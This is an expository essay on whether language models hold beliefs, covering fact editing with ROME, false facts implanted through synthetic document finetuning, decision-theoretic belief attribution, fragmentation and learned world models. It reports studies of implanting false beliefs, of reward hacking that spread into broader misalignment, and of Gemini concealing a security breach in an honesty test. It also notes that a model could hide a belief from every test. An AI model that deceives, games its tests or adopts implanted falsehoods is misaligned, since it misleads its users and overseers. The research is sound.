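A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is probably because the edit changes what the model recalls for the key produced by "Space Needle", and a prompt about Seattle's landmarks produces a different key. By this test, the edited fact is more like a card than a dot on the walker's map, because moving a dot changes both where the map shows a thing and what it shows at each place.

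Edits do have some wider effects. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. That claim wasn't part of the edit, and it fits a medical career, but it is made up. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models produce plausible new claims with no basis.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME's success confirms that tracing had found where a fact was. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already got right. For each fact, they measured how strongly tracing pointed to a given layer and how well a ROME edit at that layer worked.

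If tracing finds the right place to edit, the tracing result and editing success should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored rewordings and similar subjects instead, and with another model and another set of facts. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help most. Across all the variants and editing methods, tracing added at most about three percentage points to the variation explained.

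Their explanation is that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute. "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," they write. A successful edit therefore shows that a change at that layer can alter the answer, but not that the model had stored the fact there. Budding's claim about tacit knowledge requires only that rewordings share something at the edited layer. They must do so if an edit carries over to them, wherever the original fact was stored.

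These results neither rescue nor refute propositional modularity, which doesn't require each belief to have one address.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

Suppose someone edits a model to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It must then follow that the tower is in Italy and more than a thousand kilometres from the Louvre, that a tourist who wants to climb it should fly to Rome, and that a list of Paris landmarks should leave it out. It must also remain true that the tower is made of iron, the Louvre is in Paris, and the Leaning Tower is in Pisa.

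For a third group of questions, the right answer depends on how the tower came to be in Rome.

| Question | If workers moved it from Paris | If Eiffel's company built it in Rome |
|---|---|---|
| Where did it stand in 1889? | Paris | Rome |
| Does it appear in old photographs of Paris? | yes | no |
| Did it leave an empty site in Paris? | yes, unless someone built on it | no |
| Has anyone ever dismantled and rebuilt it? | probably | no |

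Either column is a reasonable revision, and the edit does not determine which is correct. A researcher who marks the model wrong for answering "Paris" to the first question has assumed one of the two histories, but she can fairly check whether the answers are consistent with each other. If the model's answers place the tower in Rome in 1889 and also in photographs of Paris from 1900, at least one of them is wrong under either history.

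Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. In their example, a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, and it is unclear what probability the model should then give to Obama's being American. Lewis proposed choosing the worlds most similar to the actual one, but often nobody can say which those are. The problem also affects simple edits. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he might live in many other places.

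An edit also comes with little context. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can ask who said so and what they meant, but an editing method usually gets only a prompt and a new answer. Even when the new information is clear, it can be hard to judge whether the model has updated its other beliefs correctly. If a model learns that a newly discovered animal is a vertebrate, it should adjust its confidence that the animal is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much.

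It may be unclear whose beliefs an edit should change. Some researchers think that language models simulate the many people who wrote their training text and have no beliefs of their own. If so, an edit might change one simulated writer's beliefs but not the others'. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its imitation of inconsistent writers. The test's answer key could also be wrong.

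To rule out the last possibility, Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world with known rules. In that world, someone who studied at a certain school of architecture is likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences and used Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how each related belief should change after an edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently missed those targets. Unclear targets can explain some failed edits, but not these, because the researchers knew the right answers. Cohen and colleagues had already tested ordinary pretrained models for such changes in related beliefs, which they called ripple effects. Hase and colleagues cite that work as showing that edits generalise poorly there too.

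### Forty thousand documents

A newer method, synthetic document finetuning, supplies much of the missing context. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that presuppose a false fact, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply this method can implant a fact.

Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the fact is true. The description settles some of the questions that a single sentence leaves open. For example, a description of a world where gravity follows an inverse cube law can specify whether the length of the year changes. A language model then planned types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, wrote them, and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually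 one fact at a time. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, and some concerned earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league. Others were subtle technical falsehoods, and the rest, like the inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. They compared the results with those from the most convincing of 20 prompts that asserted the fact, and with those from AlphaEdit, a more recent method that, like ROME, alters selected weights directly. AlphaEdit takes one short claim at a time, so they had to split each description into single sentences, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

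The first tests measured generality, meaning whether the model used the fact when nobody mentioned it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F, had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on documents and models given a prompt mostly acted on the false fact, except when it was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

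Slocum and colleagues tested the robustness of implanted facts by telling the models that they had been trained on something false, asking them to find errors in text that agreed with the implanted fact, and having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up. Models trained on documents usually kept it, though less reliably when it was egregious. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B with six facts, extra reasoning made almost no difference. The reported rates exclude responses that the judge found ambiguous.

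They also trained truth probes on ordinary true and false statements. For most of the implanted facts, the probes labelled the false version true and the real one false. The same happened with prompted models, even though those models gave up the false fact under pressure, so passing the probe test is weak evidence that a model holds a belief firmly.

A stricter test looked for any direction that could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even when a probe identifies a fact as false, this does not prove that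 the model disbelieves it. The probe might, for instance, detect traces of the unusually many words expressing surprise in the synthetic documents.

Models trained on documents pass many of the tests that directly edited models fail, but the training changes much more than one fact. The starting description includes some of the fact's implications, and the documents repeat them in many settings. A model trained on documents about a Roman Eiffel Tower might read that tourists photograph it on their way to the Colosseum, and would not need to work this out. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the method generalised better than training on paraphrases. Some effects did extend far beyond the description. Training on the false law of gravity changed one model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. That looks more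 like a set of connected beliefs than separately memorised answers, though it is hard to rule out that some document discussed something close to the subject.

The same law did not carry over to every task. The model used the inverse cube to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Fragmentation, the view that one agent has several partial belief states, would predict this kind of behaviour. It also fits the warning in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that a model trained on synthetic documents may be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Finding out whether it believes the implanted fact is as hard as finding out what any other model believes.

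### Does the belief shape later learning?

A belief should also affect what someone learns from new experience. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested this with reward hacking, in which a model passes a test without doing the task, such as by ending a program before the test can run. Models that learn to reward hack in training can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Earlier work had found that a prompt describing the hacking as acceptable prevents this. Jose and Stastny tried to implant the same idea before that training, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests.

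Llama 3.3 70B adopted the belief by the usual measures, defending it in debate and approving of its own hacks. But after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misalignment scale from 0 to 1, while the other models' runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The prompt did prevent the spread when Jose and Stastny used it on the original model.

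In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. The model did not already strongly associate the two. After it learned to hack, it made such judgements much more often, as the documents implied it would. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at this scale, documents can create a new association but cannot reliably override an old one. They tested one model in one training environment, and "reward hacking is acceptable" is an evaluation, which may behave differently from a plain fact about ovens. Still, the model passed the tests for deep belief while an older association continued to influence what it learned.

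Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a model separately on each false fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. Then they gave the model facts it had never seen. They counted a response as a success if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. When a user pushed back, the model gave in more often than models trained on only the fact in question.

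To measure some of the damage, they also asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones were real, and compared the average probability of "real" for the two groups. Training on documents about a single fact narrowed the gap between the two averages, while the shared model kept most of it. The single-fact models still did about as well as the original on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so those tests would not have revealed this change in answers unrelated to the implanted fact.

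### Does a model have to be coherent?

An edited model that contradicts itself has failed only if it ought to be coherent. Rules of reasoning apply to people, so a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, but they don't apply to a toaster. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that these rules also apply to some language models.

Their argument starts from the standard that a belief must be true to be correct. Someone who is not the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine being one without error, but believing it would be defective simply because it is false. This standard doesn't apply to the states of a model trained only to predict text, which are good or bad depending on how well they help predict the text. Even a false internal world model would be a success if it helped the predictions, so its parts would not be beliefs.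 But if human raters then reward the model for truthful answers, truth can become part of the purpose of its internal states. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so a model whose states have this purpose ought to avoid them.

To measure a model's degree of belief, or credence, in a proposition p, they propose asking "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the total probability of all the ways of saying yes by the total probability of all the ways of saying yes or no. If the yes answers total 0.6 and the no answers 0.2, with the rest going to evasive replies, the model's credence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The definition assumes that the model is not lying.

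They then use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. A model that gives 0.8 to "the tower is in Rome" and 0.4 to "the tower is not in Rome" has an inaccuracy of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 if the tower is in Rome, and 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 if it is not. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would score 0.18 and 0.98, which is lower in both cases. Joyce proved that any credences that break the laws of probability have a coherent alternative that is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. So a model that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent even before it knows what is true.

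Hofweber and colleagues think that a model's state should be coherent after an edit. In the Eiffel Tower case, the model may accept either history, or divide its confidence between them, as long as its answers fit together. The edit itself is neither rational nor irrational in their view. It happens to the model from outside, and current models have nothing that clearly counts as evidence, so the rules for updating on evidence do not yet apply to them.

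The argument is most vulnerable where it relies on human raters. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the training may optimize for agreement with raters instead of truth. They point out that a similar worry arises about people, who can judge what is true only by how things appear to them, and they leave it unresolved. The comparison with people is less reassuring for coherence than for truth. A person who places the tower in Rome on some days and in Paris on others will eventually travel to the wrong city, but a rater who sees one answer at a time may approve both of a model's answers, and training would then not remove the contradiction. On this view, coherence would apply to a model only as far as its raters check for it.

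Models also first learn from text that contradicts itself, so when a model gives inconsistent answers, it may be failing to be coherent or accurately modelling its data. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these two possibilities by controlling how coherent the training text is, as the experiment with the artificial world did. In that experiment, the model's probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in its training data, which they take as mostly supporting the idea that norms of coherence affect models. But a model that had only learned how often each sentence occurs would show the same pattern.

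## Why does no single disposition fix a belief?

Researchers test edited models by inferring beliefs from their answers and choices, but what an action shows about an agent's beliefs depends on what the agent wants. A model that tells a tourist to fly to Rome to climb the Eiffel Tower seems to believe that the tower is in Rome, but it might give the same advice if it believed the tower was in Paris and wanted the tourist to miss it. Researchers usually have to work out what the agent wants from its actions too.

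Dispositionalists define belief and desire in terms of each other, so a single disposition, such as recommending flights to Rome, never fixes a belief by itself. Stalnaker explains belief in terms of actions that would tend to satisfy a person's desires. On his matching account of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, to desire P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if one's beliefs were true. More surprisingly, all of someone's choices together can also fail to fix a belief.

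### Two explanations for one umbrella

Suppose a commuter thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Taking her umbrella is worth 6 to her in rain and 2 in sun, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 6 in sun. To find the expected value of an action, we multiply its value in each case by the probability of that case and add the results. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and leaving it has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3, so she takes it.

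A second commuter is more confident that it will rain but cares more about having nothing to carry if it is sunny, and she makes the same choice by the same margin.

| | First commuter | Second commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value of taking the umbrella, in rain / in sun | 6 / 2 | 4 / 4 |
| Value of leaving it, in rain / in sun | 0 / 6 | 0 / 12 |
| Expected value of taking it | 4 | 4 |
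| Expected value of leaving it | 3 | 3 |

There is a general recipe for constructing such pairs. Choose any new probabilities above zero, and rescale the values in each state of the world to compensate:

new value = old value × (old probability of the state / new probability of the state)

Here the recipe multiplies every value in rain by 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds, and every value in sun by 0.5/0.25, or 2. Each probability multiplied by its value gives the same product as before, so the expected values don't change. The two commuters will therefore also agree about raincoats, taxis and staying at home, and watching them make more choices of this kind will not help us tell their beliefs apart.

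Even certainty is hard to identify from choices. If someone never prepares for sun, we can't tell from her choices alone whether she has ruled it out or thinks it possible but values every outcome equally if the sun shines.

### What Savage's theorem assumes

Decision theorists have proved results that seem to rule such cases out. The best known is Leonard Savage's 1954 representation theorem. In Savage's theory, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world (Gaifman and Liu, 2015, *Context-Dependent Utilities*). If a person's preferences among acts obey Savage's rules, she chooses as if she were maximising expected value, and the theorem gives her a unique set of probabilities.

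Savage's probabilities are unique because he assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Suppose the first commuter is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and one that pays £10 if it is sunny. If £10 is worth the same to her in any weather, her credence in rain must be 0.5. Without that assumption, her credence could be 0.75 if £10 is worth three times as much to her when it is sunny.

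Savage's assumption rules out the second explanation, but her choices can't show whether the assumption is true, because both explanations predict the same choices. The assumption isn't always true of people. Money may be worth more or less to someone who is ill than to someone who is well, so how much insurance people buy depends on this difference as well as on how likely they think they are to fall ill.

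Treating "£10 in the rain" and "£10 in the sun" as different consequences creates a problem for Savage's proof, which uses constant acts (acts that produce the same consequence in every state). The proof would then need an act that delivers "£10 in the rain" on a sunny day. Gaifman and Liu's paper is an attempt to solve this problem.

### Interpreting Karl

Davidson and Lewis asked more broadly how someone could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings using only facts that do not already mention them. Davidson named this problem radical interpretation in 1973. In his 1974 reply, Lewis imagined an interpreter trying to get to know a man called Karl. Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter has only facts about Karl's behaviour, including which sentences he accepts as true in which circumstances, while Lewis's has every physical fact about Karl, including what happens in his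 brain.

The meaning of a speaker's words is another unknown. Suppose Karl says "Es regnet" whenever it rains nearby. He may mean that it is raining and be right nearly every time, or mean that it is dry and be wrong nearly every time. Davidson's interpreter follows the principle of charity, which favors the interpretation that makes Karl mostly right.

Under Lewis's version of charity, an interpreter attributes to Karl the beliefs and desires that someone with his history and evidence ought to have. If the commuter had seen only a forecast giving a 50% chance of rain, charity would favour the explanation on which her credence is 0.5. Rationality, the requirement that people act in line with their beliefs and desires, would not help decide between the two explanations, since both meet it.

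Lewis later added a preference for natural contents. Everything Karl has done so far with emeralds might fit either the belief that they are green or the belief that they are green if examined before the year 2100 and blue otherwise. An interpreter should choose the first belief because green things resemble one another in a way that things fitting the second description do not. Robert Williams develops the approach in his book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, where the correct interpretation is the one that makes the agent most reasonable. Chalmers describes Williams's work as combining an account of thought based on interpretation with an account of perception based on biological function.

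Wilder, a computer scientist who studies beliefs in language models, thinks that some such standard is unavoidable, because an interpreter can make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. The beliefs the interpreter settles on therefore depend heavily on the standard. Charity works for Karl because the interpreter knows what people usually notice and want, but nobody has comparable knowledge of language models. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda observe that animals mostly want to feed, flee, fight and mate, so an observer can often infer what they believe from what they do. Researchers disagree about what drives a language model, if anything does. Predicting the next word is the obvious candidate, but models may not have that goal, just as animals do not think about maximising their evolutionary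 fitness.

### The forgotten keycard

Suppose two interpretations of Karl fit everything he would ever do and satisfy every constraint. For Davidson, the content of Karl's belief is then indeterminate. Lewis can still appeal to facts about Karl's brain, although he needs the same constraints to say what those facts imply about belief.

The two interpretations might also describe the same thing in different terms. In *Realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott argues that some, but not all, representations that determine exactly the same preferences are psychologically equivalent. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are equivalent in a similar sense, and having two scales doesn't make temperature indeterminate.

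Smith and colleagues give an everyday case where indeterminacy looks plausible. Someone arrives at the office without his keycard and says he left it at home. He might believe it is on the bed, in the bedroom, on some flat surface, or in a coat pocket. Many propositions would fit what he says and does, and they suspect that no deeper fact determines which ones he believes.

The possible-worlds view solves part of the puzzle. His belief state can include worlds where the card is on the bed and worlds where it is in the coat, but exclude those where it is on the train. On this view, he believes that the card is at home but has no belief about which room it is in. Further behaviour can add some detail. If he asks his sister to check the coat first, he probably thinks the card is more likely to be there, unless the coat is just the easiest place to check.

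But he may have settled on the coat only when he had to tell his sister where to look. Before that, he may not have distinguished the coat from the bed, or have been in a state that fits either description about equally well. This indeterminacy would be shallow, because it is still true that he thinks the card is at home and not on the train.

### When speech is the only act

If a man says that a bridge is safe but walks a mile to avoid it, people usually trust his actions over his words. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can't make this check on a language model in a purely conversational setting, because all it does is say things. If it calls the bridge safe in one conversation and dangerous in another, researchers have no more reason to treat one statement than the other as the action that reveals its belief.

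In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) doubt that a language model's limited range of actions makes belief impossible. Some models control robot arms, and others write and test software over many steps, following plans they made. Even text alone may offer enough choices, since a person who could act only by typing could still have beliefs and desires.

A software agent gets its goal from the user's prompt, and each new session usually starts without memories of the last. This weakens the argument that the agent has desires of its own, but it may help an interpreter work out what the agent believes. If the model pursues the goal in the prompt, the interpreter already knows that goal, which is one of the two unknowns in the umbrella problem.

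### One model, many characters

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can lead to very different behaviour. They suggest two replies. One is that each session creates a different agent, so an instance playing chess and an instance writing poetry have different beliefs and aims. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the variation, and that the model often says things it doesn't believe.

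A model that changes its answer is not always unstable, because the prompt may have given it new evidence. A person who reads that a shop has closed for good will also stop saying that it shuts at six. It is hard to tell whether a prompt has changed what the model believes, given it a role to play, or led it to lie.

Smith and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using Google's Gemini models. One prompt, from a published test of honesty, cast the model as a secret service agent who was guarding documents under the White House and had to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it wrote the scene as fiction, describing its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. When Smith and colleagues told models given prompts from this test to stop role-playing and describe themselves, the models almost always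 described themselves as Gemini.

Another prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. This time, Gemini usually went on describing itself as Qwen even when instructed to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than just getting it to obey, because a prompt telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did prompts that gave it much less plausible identities.

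That conclusion is reasonable, since nothing else in the conversation indicated who had made the model. It also means that researchers cannot assume a model holds the same belief from one conversation to the next. If Gemini calls itself Qwen after such a prompt, its statement is false but may not be a lie.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Even within one conversation, it is unclear which of a model's outputs gives its degree of belief. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines the measures researchers use. For example, a researcher who asks a model for the capital of Kazakhstan can ask how sure it is of its answer, repeat the question many times and count how often it gives the same answer, or look up the probabilities it assigns to the possible next words.

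These measures can disagree. Kazakhstan's capital is Astana, which was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Astana" and 0.3 to "Nur-Sultan", the split reflects uncertainty about which name to use, since the total for the city is 0.9. To measure the model's belief about the city, a researcher has to group the answers that name it, as a coarse-grained account of content would recommend. Counting repeated answers raises another problem, because the counts depend on temperature, a setting that controls how often the system chooses less probable words. A researcher can change the temperature without changing the network.

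Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also warn that even if a model has credences, the usual ways of measuring them might give inaccurate results.

### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions, while assuming very little about the models' preferences. They gave patient descriptions to GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate one, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out, or deferred the decision.

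They assumed that the value of a decision depends only on whether the patient has the condition. Without this assumption, someone could explain any set of decisions by supposing that the model prefers to make exactly those decisions about those patients, whatever it believes about their health.

In one test, they checked whether the stated probability reflects everything the model knows that bears on the diagnosis. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to each of a hundred patients and diagnoses forty of them. If those forty turn out to be ill more often than the other sixty, the model was using information that the stated probability didn't reflect. All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though mostly by small margins. Predicting who was ill from both the decision and the stated probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the error by an average of about 15%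 for Llama-4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other models.

A second test checked whether the models made decisions better suited to ill patients when they stated higher probabilities. Only Llama-4 Scout on childhood fever clearly failed. Probabilities that guided decisions well could still be inconsistent with one another. For example, if 40% of a group smoke, and the risk is 0.3 for smokers and 0.1 for the rest, the risk for someone in the group whose smoking status is unknown should be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18. The models usually violated such rules by more than a simple statistical baseline did.

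The umbrella problem still partly applies to the comparison with decisions. Suppose a model's true credences were the squares of the probabilities it states, so that a stated 0.5 meant 0.25 and a stated 0.9 meant 0.81. Squaring keeps the patients in the same order, so both decision tests would give the same results. Yamin and colleagues say that passing shows only that a model behaves like some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs. They add that a sophisticated deceiver could pass too.

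*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models deciding whether to take on contracts they might fail to complete. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success. The researchers used a model's decisions to infer how it valued profit, assuming only that it should prefer more profit to less.

### One number behind sixteen answers

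Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a belief behind many different outputs. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked nine models for 16 separate responses, consisting of three probability judgements and 13 yes/no decisions.

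They then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses to a case. For each yes/no decision, they fitted this equation:

logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

α and β can differ from one decision to another, but β must be positive, so "yes" always becomes more likely as z rises. Roughly, α reflects how willing the model is to say yes, and β how sharply its choice depends on z. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest.

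For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the single probability they gave when asked improved on guessing by over 90% as much as an estimate based on all the other responses did.

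Some decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt told the model to act if the probability was above one-third. Another offered a bet that won two points or lost one, and a third penalised missing a real case twice as heavily as a false alarm. Anyone who simply maximises expected points should act above one-third in all three. Weaker models often acted at different levels of z depending on the wording, and many were more reluctant to bet. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models.

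The matched prompts help with the umbrella problem because they specify the payoffs. Without specified payoffs, z has no scale of its own, so Smolin and Wilder set its scale by matching it to the models' stated probabilities. When a strong model acts close to the one-third its instructions imply, its stated probabilities begin to look like real credences. This inference still assumes that the model has adopted the payoffs it was given.

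They also tested whether beliefs belong to a model or to a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So separate conversations develop somewhat different beliefs, as Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply would suggest. But answers from one conversation usually helped predict those in another, which suggests that much of the belief comes from the shared weights.

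### Three readings of a conflict

Suppose a model says a bridge is probably closed when asked, but plans delivery routes across it. On one reading, the model has no belief about the bridge, and each prompt merely produces a separate pattern of text.

Another explanation is that the model's beliefs are fragmented. In 1982, Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, so a single belief state containing them would rule out every possible world. According to Lewis, different fragments of his beliefs guided him on different occasions, and he never used all three beliefs at once.

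Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a decision theory. They represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each linked to a condition under which the agent uses it. *Comments on Elga and Rayo* (2021) describes this as an access table. The model's table might give the bridge a 0.8 chance of being closed when someone asks about it and a 0.1 chance when the model is planning a route. The rational action in each condition is the one with the highest expected value under that condition's credences.

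The remaining interpretation is that the model has one belief state and expresses it badly. The state might rule out most worlds where the bridge is open, while the route planner uses that information poorly. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* draws a related distinction for people, between information divided among separate states and information in one representation that the thinker has trouble processing.

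To tell the readings apart, a researcher needs many answers, and she should specify the stakes to reduce the influence of unknown desires. For example, she could tell the model that a detour takes 10 extra minutes and vary the delay that a closed bridge would cause. If the model starts choosing the detour only when that delay reaches 100 minutes, its implied credence that the bridge is closed is 10/100, or 0.1. She can repeat the test with fifty bridges and compare the implied credences with those the model states.

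| Test | No belief | Fragmented beliefs | One state, poorly expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword each task many times | answers vary without a pattern | answers agree within each kind of task | answers scatter around a steady value |
| Rank the bridges by stated and by implied credence | neither ranking is stable | both are stable, but they differ | the rankings match, though the numbers may not |
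| Mention that a barge has hit the bridge | effects are erratic | one kind of answer may change without the other | both change in the same direction |
| Ask about the bridge just before the route task | no reliable effect | the routes may come to fit the answer | the mismatch mostly remains |

In practice the results may be less clear. A model might have beliefs about famous bridges and none about obscure ones, or it might have one belief state that it expresses badly in several ways. Giving the model extra time to reason is another useful test, since this should help a model that has trouble processing information more than one that needs a reminder to use it.

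On Smolin and Wilder's three tasks, the strongest models look most like agents with one belief state. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models may have a common degree of belief that they convert inconsistently into numbers. However, the prompts described each case in full, so the models had to recall little from their weights, and fragmentation seems more likely when a task depends on recall. The model that used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but rejected it when asked to criticise a text, is a better candidate for fragmentation. The test also concerns one unknown at a time, so a good score does not show how a model connects one fact with another, which the museum and trains example requires.

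The idea of fragmentation is useful only if a few fragments account for many answers, including answers that researchers did not use to identify the fragments. If researchers posited a separate fragment for every prompt, the idea could fit any set of answers and would predict no more than the claim that the model has no beliefs.

Insincerity is harder to rule out. To check whether a model is trying to please its users, researchers can tell it that one user hopes the bridge is open and another hopes it is closed, and see whether its answers change to match. But a model that consistently hid a belief, in its choices as well as its words, would appear to believe something else on every test in the table. Davidson would say that if it did this in every possible circumstance, it would have no hidden belief.

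## How much of a world model can be worked out from behaviour?

Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number could predict many of a model's answers about a single unknown, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. A world model covers many unknowns and how they change. An observer might be unable to work out a system's world model from its behaviour, even if she knows the system's goal and has no reason to think it is hiding anything. The research seems to conflict. Some networks behave almost perfectly without following any consistent model of their surroundings, but there is also a proof that a sufficiently capable agent must contain an accurate model, which an observer can recover from its choices.

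### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They used records of real taxi rides to generate three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths under varying traffic, and random walks. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. In their data, Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them, but they did not give the transformers a map.

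On trips that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the routes the networks gave were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all of the networks' individual turns were also legal.

A long run of legal turns is weak evidence of a map, however. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. The only illegal move is to add to a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

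A better test has to check longer sequences of moves. For any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, the Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that if two states are really different, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence can be hard to find. For one pair of Connect Four boards, the shortest such sequence has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

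Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from the theorem. The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A driver who goes east and then north often ends up at the same corner as one who goes north and then east, and the same turns are legal from there. A network fails on a pair of routes if it allows some continuation after one but not after the other. (It "allows" a continuation if it gives each turn a probability above 1%.)

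The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different states, so some continuations are legal after only one of them. Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of the real distinctions that the network makes.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | nearly 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
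| Shortest paths, varying traffic | nearly 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | nearly 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A network with a perfect map would score 1 on every measure. The network trained on random routes almost always told different places apart, but in about half the cases it also treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. The low distinction scores of the other two networks are harder to interpret, because a network that has learned to give efficient directions would plausibly assign less than 1% to a legal but pointless turn even if its map is correct. This does not explain the compression scores, because the best way onward from a corner does not depend on how the driver got there.

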